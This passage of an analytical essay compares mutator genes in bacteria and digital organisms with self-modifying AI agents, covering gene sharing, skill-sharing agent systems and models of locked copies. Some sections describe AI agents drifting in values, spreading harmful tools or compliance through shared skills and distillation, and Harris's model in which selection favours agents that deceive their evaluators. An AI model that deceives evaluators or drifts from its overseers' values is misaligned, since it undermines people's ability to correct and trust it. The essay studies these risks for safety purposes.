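The diploid results fit the theory. The mutators rose in the populations without sex but never rose like this in those with sex. The researchers later tested three of the mutators that had evolved without sex and found them about 9 per cent fitter than the ordinary strain, although the two strains had been nearly equally fit at the start.

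The haploid result doesn't fit. These populations had no recombination, so mutators should have been able to hitchhike, but they declined in every population. The most likely explanation is that most mutations that do severe harm are recessive. An intact second copy of the gene hides their damage, and haploid cells have no second copy. The haploid mutator was already 2.4 per cent less fit than the ordinary strain before the experiment began.

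This undermines the comparison between sexual and asexual diploids, because the sexual populations went through a haploid stage as spores and the asexual ones didn't. Mutators also lost more with sex than they gained without it, so exposure of recessive damage could explain their decline even if recombination had no effect. The researchers also couldn't rule out direct harm from losing *MSH2*, which has other functions in the cell. A fairer test would put the asexual diploids through a haploid stage as well. An experiment on AI agents could have the same flaw if, for example, agents that received transferred tools also had to pass a check that the others skipped.

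### Gene exchange between bacteria

Bacteria reproduce asexually, but they can acquire DNA from other cells through horizontal gene transfer. *Mutators and sex in bacteria* (Tenaillon, Le Nagard and colleagues, 2000) found in simulations that even rare transfers can greatly weaken selection for mutators. Raynes and colleagues cite estimates that horizontal gene transfer may account for 1.6 to 32.6 per cent of some bacterial genomes, and suggest that it may help explain why natural mutation rates haven't risen further.

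The bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* takes up loose DNA from its surroundings. Engelmoer, Donaldson and Rozen (2013), in *Conservative Sex and the Benefits of Transformation in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, compared eight populations of a strain that can do this with eight of a version that can't, over 1,000 generations. Three of the populations without DNA uptake, and none of those with it, collected between two and eight times as many mutations as the others, which suggests that mutators had taken over in those three.

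Finding all three mutator populations in the group without uptake is weak evidence by itself, because it would happen one time in ten even if uptake made no difference. But direct tests of mutation frequency showed a difference in the same direction, and that difference was statistically clear. Engelmoer and colleagues think it a strong possibility that uptake separates mutator alleles from the mutations they cause, but say they are uncertain. Uptake might instead have replaced broken repair genes with intact ones, which would remove mutators directly.

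Sniegowski's 2017 lecture slides include an unpublished *E. coli* experiment in which populations with more recombination had fewer mutators after about two weeks, but he calls the effect "difficult to demonstrate conclusively".

### What sharing does to self-modifiers

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose *PNAS* paper distinguishes breeders from ecosystems, also compare AI with bacteria that exchange genes. A bacterium can acquire a resistance gene that evolved in another lineage. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they argue that a language model could similarly identify the abilities it needs, then find and incorporate code that provides them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they also include model merges and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model) among the ways AI systems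 could preserve and recombine useful changes.

They present this as a reason to expect fast evolution. The bacterial simulations suggest that it should also weaken a mutator effect. Both can be true, because the population as a whole can improve faster while the agents that found the improvements gain less from having found them.

Unlike in recombination, an AI agent that shares an improvement also keeps it. The association between self-modification and the improvement still decays in the same way. If a fraction $h$ of the agents that lack the improvement receive it each round, whether or not they modify themselves, the gap between the shares of self-modifiers and fixed agents that have it is multiplied by $1-h$ each round. So $h$ replaces $r$ in the formula above.

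The example of the invented company shows how much passing improvements between lineages could matter. This version again has 100 self-modifiers and 900 fixed agents, and 30 edits in 100 are ruinous. The only change is that the company now ends each round by installing the improvement in some of the agents that lack it.

| Agents lacking the improvement that receive it each round | Self-modifiers' share after 3 rounds | After 6 | After 9 |
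|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 27.2% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| All | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even at 1 per cent, sharing eventually reverses the self-modifiers' spread. A fixed agent with the improvement leaves two copies per round, while a self-modifier with the improvement leaves 1.4 on average because it keeps making ruinous edits. If editing did no damage, sharing the improvement with everyone would stop self-modifiers from becoming more common but wouldn't make them rarer.

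In this example, the self-modifiers bear the whole burden of the search, and all the agents get the results. If the company wants further improvements, it has to keep some self-modifiers on purpose, which is direct selection.

### Agents that learn from other lineages

Some systems of self-modifying agents now share experience between lineages. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) choose two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest neighbours. They pool the two parents' records, which include earlier changes to each agent's code and a detailed log of a task it failed. Each parent then studies the whole pool and edits its own code to produce a child.

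With sharing, the best agent solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. A version modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which lineages stay separate, reached 56.7 per cent after producing the same number of agents. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool changes that had driven the improvement. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, and the best without had five. Without sharing, other lineages had found the remaining four, but the best agent didn't descend from those lineages. Beneficial mutations are lost in the same way when they compete in an asexual population, and sharing avoided most of this loss.

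The *Mendel Gödel Machine* is more selective about what passes between lineages. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, start from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the success of their descendants, and change the evidence that an agent sees when it edits itself. An edit can draw on one of three things:

- one task that the agent failed
- the agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed
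- its own attempt at a task and an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage

Liu and colleagues call the last of these cross-lineage hybridization. If only one agent failed the task, the system edits that agent. If both failed, it edits the one from the higher-scoring lineage. The agent under revision reads both records, looks for something useful in how the other agent worked, and writes its own version, so no code is pasted from one agent into the other. When the system picks the next test, it gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, to create more such comparisons.

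Liu and colleagues say the advantage comes from narrowing down the fault. Suppose a task depends on five parts of an agent's program, and the agent fails because one of them is broken. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in five chance of picking the broken one. If another agent's success rules out three of the five, the chance rises to one in two.

The full system started from an agent that solved 50.8 per cent of about 60 Polyglot tasks and reached 93.2 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Without hybridization, it reached 74.6 per cent. This version still had an extra source of evidence but scored slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so gaps of a few points probably reflect chance. The drop of nearly 19 points without hybridization is harder to attribute to chance, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent repeats.

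In both systems, an agent takes up another's improvements by editing itself. A fixed agent couldn't do this, and an agent that seldom edited itself would presumably take up fewer. This kind of sharing evens out differences among self-modifiers but doesn't help fixed agents, so it may not weaken the first link, and could even strengthen it by making edits more likely to succeed.

Shared skills are different, because an agent can use one without changing its own program. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents in separate Minecraft worlds. Each agent wrote small programs, called skills, for jobs such as gathering materials. The system shared every skill unaltered with the whole group, so even an agent that never wrote one could have used them all. By day 30 of the game, each agent could use about 132 skills and had written about 44 of them. Between 62 and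 65 per cent of the skills that agents called were written by another agent.

It is less clear how much the group gained from sharing. Six of 30 agents obtained obsidian, a late milestone in the game, compared with two of 30 when the researchers turned sharing off. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which improvements can leave the agent that found them?

A program with clear inputs and outputs is the easiest improvement to move between lineages. In the main Minecraft experiment, 94 per cent of calls to another agent's skill ran without an error. An editing tool or a test runner for coding agents should move about as easily. An engineer can also read such a tool before adding it to a product that never edits itself.

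Written advice is less dependable. Yuan and colleagues normally had a language model merge the agents' notes into general rules before sharing them. When they shared the notes word for word, none of 30 agents obtained obsidian. Two of them had the complete procedure and the matching skills, followed the procedure for days, and still failed. The system kept some memories private, such as where an agent had left a chest in its own world, because they were useful only to that agent.

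Changes to the way an agent organises its work are hard to separate from the rest of its program. Weng and colleagues list edits made to their best agents. A new tool for extracting snippets of code added 0.10 to the score, while a change to how the agent handled tests added 0.22. Three successive revisions to the editing tools added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. Someone who wanted the last revision would probably need the first two as well.

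The whole program around a model moves easily to a different model. Liu and colleagues took a program that had evolved with one model and ran it on another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It solved 75 per cent of 60 software tasks, compared with 45 per cent for the starting program. But this transfers everything in the program, including any tendency to edit itself, so it leaves linkage intact.

Improvements in the weights are the hardest to isolate. An adapter normally works only with the model it was trained for, and merging usually requires models with the same structure. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, works between models with different structures, but it can't easily transfer a single skill on its own because the new model learns from whatever the answers contain.

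A mutator effect should therefore be weakest where most gains come from separate tools and strongest where they come from many connected changes that people can only copy together. People may also copy the editing procedure itself, as Zhang and colleagues did with their hyperagents. If developers install one in other agents because it works well, self-modification spreads between lineages by direct selection.

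### Do value changes travel with the improvement?

Transferring one part of an agent leaves most of the agent's value changes behind. In an earlier example, a line that edited itself in each of 100 rounds picked up about five value changes. If those are spread evenly across ten files and the company transfers one file, each recipient gets half a value change on average. A company that takes one file from each of ten such agents gets about five again, though it can inspect each file separately.

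The second link survives the transfer if the transferred part contains the value change. Memories can carry such a change into agents that didn't form them. When Shao and colleagues gave leading models ready-made work histories, the models followed the bad lessons in them. Copying SE-Agent's notes on fixing software into another agent might likewise make it refuse fewer malicious requests.

A shared skill could change what an agent does without changing anything else about the agent. In Yuan and colleagues' system, a call to a skill counts as a success if it returns without an error, and the skills with the best records appear in every agent's prompt. If coding agents shared tools this way, a tool that deleted files without asking would build up a good record as long as it returned no errors. The agent that wrote a skill can also revise it, and the new version reaches the rest of the group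 immediately, so one agent's edit could change the behavior of agents that had never edited themselves.

Distillation could spread a value change in a similar way. If self-modification has made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests and its answers show this, a model trained on those answers would probably learn that willingness along with the skill. The value change could spread this way even if the new model has no tendency to modify itself.

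None of the three sharing systems was tested for any of this. Weng and colleagues warn that agents may evolve in ways people didn't intend, and Liu and colleagues say they did no dedicated safety audit of the agents they evolved.

Sharing can also restore something a lineage has lost. Weng and colleagues deliberately broke part of an agent's program and paired the agent with a working relative. The pair repaired the fault in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for a broken agent alone. The pooled records came from coding tasks, however, so they would help an agent notice a broken editing tool but not that it had stopped asking for permission, unless that made it fail a task.

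## Does selection later favour agents that stop changing?

Selection can favour agents that stop modifying themselves once few useful changes remain. A mutator still produces harmful mutations after the beneficial ones have run out, so a line that mutates less will leave more descendants. This has happened in bacteria and in evolving computer programs, and a mathematical model predicts it for self-designing AIs under certain conditions. But an agent that stops editing itself keeps the changes it has already made, including any changes in its values.

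The improved line in the invented company grew only 1.4-fold per round, because three edits in ten were ruinous. If one of the 918 improved agents in round nine stopped editing itself, its line would double every round. Twenty rounds later, that line would outnumber all the improved agents that kept editing themselves.

The outcome changes if a second improvement remains to be found. Suppose it raised the number of copies from two to four. A self-modifying line that found it would multiply 2.8-fold per round and overtake the line that had stopped changing.

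A population is near a fitness peak when few mutations could still improve it. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that beneficial mutations become rarer as a population approaches a peak, which led theorists to predict that mutation rates would fall in constant environments. Wylie and colleagues' threshold leads to the same prediction. If each beneficial mutation raises fitness by 10 per cent, selection favours mutators in a population of 10,000 as long as more than about one mutation in 1,000 is beneficial. Once adaptation has reduced that proportion to one in 10,000, selection acts against them.

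### Bacteria whose mutation rates fell

One of Lenski's *E. coli* populations became a mutator through a mutation in the repair gene *mutT*, and later mutations in *mutY* partly reversed the change. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) estimates that the *mutT* mutation raised the mutation rate about 150-fold and that the *mutY* mutations then reduced it by 40 to 60 per cent. Losing *mutY* makes an ordinary cell a mutator, but in a cell that already lacks *mutT*, the loss prevents some of the errors.

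*Changing Mutation Rates*, an account of Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), estimates that a hundredfold mutator loses about 1 per cent of its fitness. The ancestral bacteria acquired about 0.0005 mutations per genome in each generation, so about 95 per cent of a hundredfold mutator's offspring have no new mutation. Halving the mutator's rate would raise its fitness by about half a per cent. That gain matters little while mutations that add several per cent are available, but it matters more as the remaining improvements get smaller.

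Two lineages in the population lowered their rates independently, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but neither returned to the ancestral rate. The LTEE page suggests that partial reductions have an advantage while adaptation continues. A cell that halves a hundredfold rate produces half as many harmful mutations as before, but still 50 times as many beneficial ones as a cell that returns to normal. Like the supply formula, which Wylie and colleagues found unreliable, this reasoning treats evolution as a race to produce the next winning mutation. The reasoning may explain why the reductions were small, but the figure of 50 probably overstates the advantage.

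Bacteria can also lower their mutation rates without repairing the broken gene. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* describes 1,500 generations of a strain with a deletion in *mutS*. Some descendants still had the deletion but mutated at less than a thirty-fifth of the original rate. The researchers think this was a side effect of traits that raised fitness, such as lower levels of DNA-damaging reactive oxygen. Similarly, an AI agent might edit itself less because of a change that people selected for another reason, such as finishing tasks in fewer steps.

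In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, *E. coli* adapted to rising concentrations of ethanol, and mutation rates fell quickly whenever the concentration stayed constant. Sequencing showed that none of the broken repair genes had reverted, so mutations elsewhere had probably compensated.

However, selection doesn't always remove mutators from an adapted population. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, found *E. coli* in mouse guts that mutated about 1,000 times as fast as normal and coexisted with slower lineages for more than 1,000 generations. The pattern of mutations suggested that a typical harmful one reduced fitness by no more than 0.01 per cent, so selection against it would be weak. *Adapting the engine to the fuel* describes another possibility, in which mutators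 reorganise their genomes so that mutations do less damage. Self-modifying agents could do something similar by dividing their code into parts that fail separately, and they would then gain less from no longer modifying themselves.

### How a rare non-mutator can take over

Jain and James (2017), in *Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators*, calculated the chance that one cell with a lower mutation rate will displace a well-adapted population of mutators. The cell inherits the harmful mutations of the mutator it arose from, and these can cancel the benefit of mutating less.

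Let $U$ be the number of harmful mutations that a mutator adds per generation, $u$ the number that the new cell adds, and $s$ the fraction of fitness that each one costs. If the new cell has inherited $k$ harmful mutations, its line has a lasting advantage only when, approximately,

$$k s < U-u .$$

If harmful mutations are severe, selection removes them quickly and most mutators carry none. The new line's chance of taking over is then about $2(U-u)$. With $U=0.05$, a cell that cuts its rate a hundredfold has about a 10 per cent chance, and one that halves its rate has a 5 per cent chance.

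When harmful mutations are mild, small reductions in the mutation rate are much less likely to succeed. If each mutation lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent, the average mutator carries 50. A cell that cuts its rate a hundredfold can still spread if it inherited up to 49, and nearly half of mutators have that few. But a cell that only halves its rate can have inherited no more than about 25, and fewer than one mutator in 10,000 has so few. Even the hundredfold reduction takes over only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

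These figures leave out beneficial mutations, which were still occurring in Lenski's population when its mutation rate halved. When Jain and James included them, a small supply of beneficial mutations unexpectedly raised the non-mutator's chance of taking over, while a larger supply lowered it by reducing the mutators' mutational load.

If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a habit of not editing themselves is most likely to spread from an agent that has accumulated little damage. Only damage to performance matters, so the habit could spread just as easily from an agent whose values had changed, as long as the change didn't affect its work.

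### How low can the rate go?

The biologist Michael Lynch argues that genetic drift limits how far selection can lower a mutation rate, a limit he calls the drift barrier. Each reduction leaves fewer harmful mutations to prevent, so the next one brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift. Mutations that damage repair genes are also more common than mutations that improve them, so a rate that falls below the barrier tends to rise again.

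Halving a harmful mutation rate of $U$ raises fitness by about $U/2$. Drift starts to outweigh a benefit of that size when

$$\frac{U}{2} \approx \frac{1}{N_e},$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It is often much smaller than the actual number of individuals. By this rough rule, the barrier is at one harmful mutation per 500 births when $N_e$ is 1,000, and one per 50 births when it is 100.

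The theory predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller effective populations, and *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* cites work by Lynch that supports this. *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2022) argues that the performance of other cellular traits may also depend on effective population size.

A company with 100 agents would therefore be left with more self-editing than one with 10,000, if selection on performance were the only thing reducing it. The barrier also applies only to harmful edits. Agents that caught nearly all their ruinous edits before making them could keep editing themselves often without selection acting against it.

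### Could the rate keep rising instead?

Gerrish, Colato and colleagues (2007) argue in *Complete genetic linkage can subvert natural selection* that mutation rates in an asexual population can climb until the population can no longer tolerate them. The next successful mutation is more likely to arise in a line with an above-average mutation rate. When that line takes over, the average rises, and some of its descendants mutate faster still. Recombination would interrupt this process, but without it each takeover can raise the rate further.

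Jain's rule that a mutator's benefit must exceed its extra load suggests a limit on the harm mutators can do. Ten sweeps that each brought a 5 per cent benefit could add about fifty harmful mutations per hundred births, but that load would only cancel the gains. For the mutation rate to become intolerable, it seems mutators must sometimes take over before their extra damage has had its full effect.

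Mutation rates have increased repeatedly in some experiments. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* cites an antibiotic experiment in which a mutator strain of *E. coli* repeatedly acquired mutations that raised its rate. Rates also rose further in some of Singh and colleagues' small populations.

Other evidence suggests that mutation rates usually stop climbing. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* followed strains with different mutation rates for 3,000 generations. Some populations with the highest rates adapted less than the others, and their mutation rates fell sharply. *Estimation of the SNP Mutation Rate in Two Vegetatively Propagating Species* reports a low mutation rate in duckweed, a plant that reproduces mostly without sex. This suggests that strongly beneficial mutations may be too rare for mutators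 to spread. The process Gerrish and colleagues describe needs a continuing supply of such mutations, so it seems a greater risk during rapid adaptation than near a fitness peak.

For AI agents, the danger would be greatest if a company kept raising its demands and always copied the agent that had just found the latest improvement. Even then, ruined agents would eventually become too common for the company to ignore, but it might still overlook agents whose values had changed.

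### Mutation rates in digital organisms

Avida is a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that solve logic problems get more processing time and so reproduce faster. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used Avida to compare the mutation rate that selection produces with the rate that works best in the long run.

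Researchers first ran populations of self-copying programs at fifteen fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The populations that ended up fittest had a rate of about 4.6 mutations per copy. The researchers then let each program inherit its parent's mutation rate, with small changes. The rates settled far below 4.6, whether they had started above or below it, and these populations ended up much less fit than those fixed at the best rate. The result held when the researchers changed the tasks, the founding program and the way that rates varied.

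Clune and colleagues matched programs that mutated at the best long-term rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the unchanging programs drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations, before their inability to improve could put them at a disadvantage.

Clune and colleagues suspected that the problem was the number of steps an improvement takes. If an improvement needs several mutations, and the intermediate stages are worse than the starting point, a mutator has to persist for a long time before the improvement appears. They tested this in simpler environments where they could control the number of harmful intermediate stages. Populations evolved mutation rates close to the long-term optimum when there were none or very few of these stages, but far below it when there were more.

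In 250 competitions between mutators with the best long-term rate and mutators with a quarter of that rate, the faster mutators won 149 times, the slower ones won 24 times, and 77 runs were undecided. They also removed the wait for the improvement by starting one of the faster mutators with it already in place. The faster mutators then won 242 times, and the slower ones never won.

A low mutation rate can also reinforce itself, because the next improvement takes longer to appear, which gives programs with even lower rates more time to spread. This is the reverse of the spiral that Gerrish and colleagues describe, even though Avida's programs are also asexual.

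The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent required temporary drops in performance along the way. If many improvements to AI agents do too, a company that selects strictly on current performance could end up with agents that stop modifying themselves while large improvements are still available.

A changing environment can keep mutation rates high. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues ran Avida populations for about 30,000 generations in environments that rewarded and penalised different tasks. Some stayed constant, and others switched between two sets of tasks at different speeds.

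When populations started at one mutation per 1,000 copied instructions, the typical final rate was about 0.9 per 1,000 if the environment switched every 30 generations and about 0.007 per 1,000 if it stayed constant. Rates also fell sharply when the environment switched every three generations, presumably because populations had no time to adapt before it switched back. Populations that started at a tenth of that mutation rate showed the same contrast but ended at different values, so the rates may not have stabilized.

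Kumawat and colleagues then gave the evolved programs 127 new tasks. Descendants of programs from the environment that switched every 30 generations learned roughly 42 of them, compared with 30 for the original program and 18 for programs from the fastest-switching environment. Transferring the evolved mutation rates into other programs reproduced the difference.

Clune and colleagues also tested environments that changed, and the mutation rates that evolved were still too low to give the highest fitness in the long run. Kumawat and colleagues compared evolved rates with the rates that gave programs the most mutants suited to the other environment, not with the rate that gives the highest long-run fitness. Their results show that environmental change can preserve a high mutation rate, but not that selection finds the best one.

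New tasks, tools and underlying models could all act as environmental changes for AI agents. A company that often changed what it wanted from its agents might keep self-modifying agents common for longer than one that kept giving them the same work.

Agents could also benefit from self-editing without continuing to do it. An *E. coli* cell has on average one molecule of Ada, a protein that repairs DNA, so by chance some cells have none and mutate faster until they make one. Lobinska, Pilpel and Ram (2023), in *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution*, found in their model that such temporary mutators can speed up adaptation if the high mutation rate lasts long enough to stay with the mutations it produces. Similarly, an agent might edit itself heavily for a few rounds because of a note in its memory, then lose the note when people copy only its code.

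### Locked copies in Harris's model

In Harris's model of self-designing AIs, each program designs its own successors, which may have little in common with it. Harris represents the possible programs as an infinite tree, in which each program branches to the successors it might design and no lineage returns to an earlier program. People control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants, but they don't control which successors it designs.

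Fitness need not rise in this model. A program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on for ever. What determines a line's success is its lineage exponent. If a program has $Z(t)$ descendants after $t$ generations, this long-run growth rate is

$$g=\lim_{t\to\infty} Z(t)^{1/t},$$

when this limit exists. A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total already includes everything that the descendant produces. Over time, branches with lower exponents shrink to a negligible share of the population.

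Harris then adds locked copies, which have the same fitness as the program that made them and produce only identical copies of themselves. Suppose that every program, however much its ancestors have changed, makes a locked copy at least 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that fitness has a ceiling, so there is a limit to how many copies any reachable program can leave. Harris proves that locked copies then take over, and that almost all of them eventually have a fitness close to the ceiling.

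Unlocked programs keep losing part of their growth to locked ones. If a program can leave at most two copies per generation, and at most 90 per cent of an unlocked program's offspring are unlocked, the unlocked population can grow no more than 1.8-fold per generation. A locked program that leaves 1.9 copies will outgrow it, because all its offspring are locked. If a locked and an unlocked line have the same fitness, and the unlocked one finds no improvement, the locked line still grows about eight times as much over 20 generations ($1/0.9^{20}$).

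Harris also considers programs that have a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves, without locking it. The population's average fitness can then keep fluctuating and never settle near the ceiling, because an unlocked successor, even an exact copy, may design something worse in the next generation.

If fitness has no ceiling, locked copies may not take over, because unlocked programs can keep finding improvements large enough to make up for the offspring they lose to locking. For example, if each unlocked generation is always 5 per cent fitter than the last and programs lock 10 per cent of their offspring, unlocked programs settle at about half the population. If each generation is only 1 per cent fitter, they settle at about a fifth. Harris also describes a case where fitness rises so quickly that each new program outgrows all earlier locked ones, yet most of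 its offspring are useless. Nearly 90 per cent of the population can then have zero fitness at a given moment, even as average fitness grows.

Fitness would have a ceiling if the number of copies people made of an agent depended only on a test score that can't exceed 100 per cent. Locked copies also need their fitness to stay constant, and a company could make them obsolete by changing its tasks. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of code, so it doesn't cover a company that installs new tools in otherwise fixed agents.

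Companies can make locked copies by saving a version of an agent and switching off self-editing in every copy. Leaving this to the agents would be risky because one might edit out the rule requiring it to make locked copies, and Harris's proof applies only if every program makes them.

Locking freezes an agent's whole program, not only its values. A locked agent can't drift any further, but it also can't fix a security flaw or learn to use a new tool. An agent that protected only its goals, as Omohundro expects advanced AIs to do, could keep improving, and Harris's theorem doesn't apply to it.

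A locked agent may also have bad values. Harris considers a population in which fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two traits vary independently, and neither makes the other harder to achieve. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, the population evolves towards the highest reachable level of both. Locking would then preserve capable agents that are also highly deceptive. Harris suggests that automated tests could remove the selection for deceiving people, although agents might still exploit flaws in the tests.

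### Earlier changes remain

A lower mutation rate slows the arrival of new mutations but doesn't remove old ones. In Jain and James's model, when a non-mutator line replaces the mutators, every member inherits all the harmful mutations that the line's founder carried. Some of the gut bacteria that Ramiro and colleagues studied had accumulated more than 600 mutations, and would have kept them even if their mutation rate had returned to normal.

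Values would behave the same way. The earlier line, which edits itself once per round, picks up about five value changes in 100 rounds. If it then edits itself a tenth as often for another 100 rounds, its total rises to about 5.5. If it stops editing itself completely, it keeps the five changes it already has.

A later edit could undo one of those changes by chance, but it would have to reverse that particular change, and an agent that seldom edits itself has fewer chances to do so. Selection could restore the old value only if the change made people copy the agent less. The decline in self-editing has a separate cause, which is selection against edits that damage performance.

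Stopping does make repair easier, because no later self-edit will bring back a change that a developer has reversed. The developer could find the five changes by running the same tests on the agent and on a copy saved before the self-editing began. A locked copy made after the changes wouldn't help, because it would have the same altered values.
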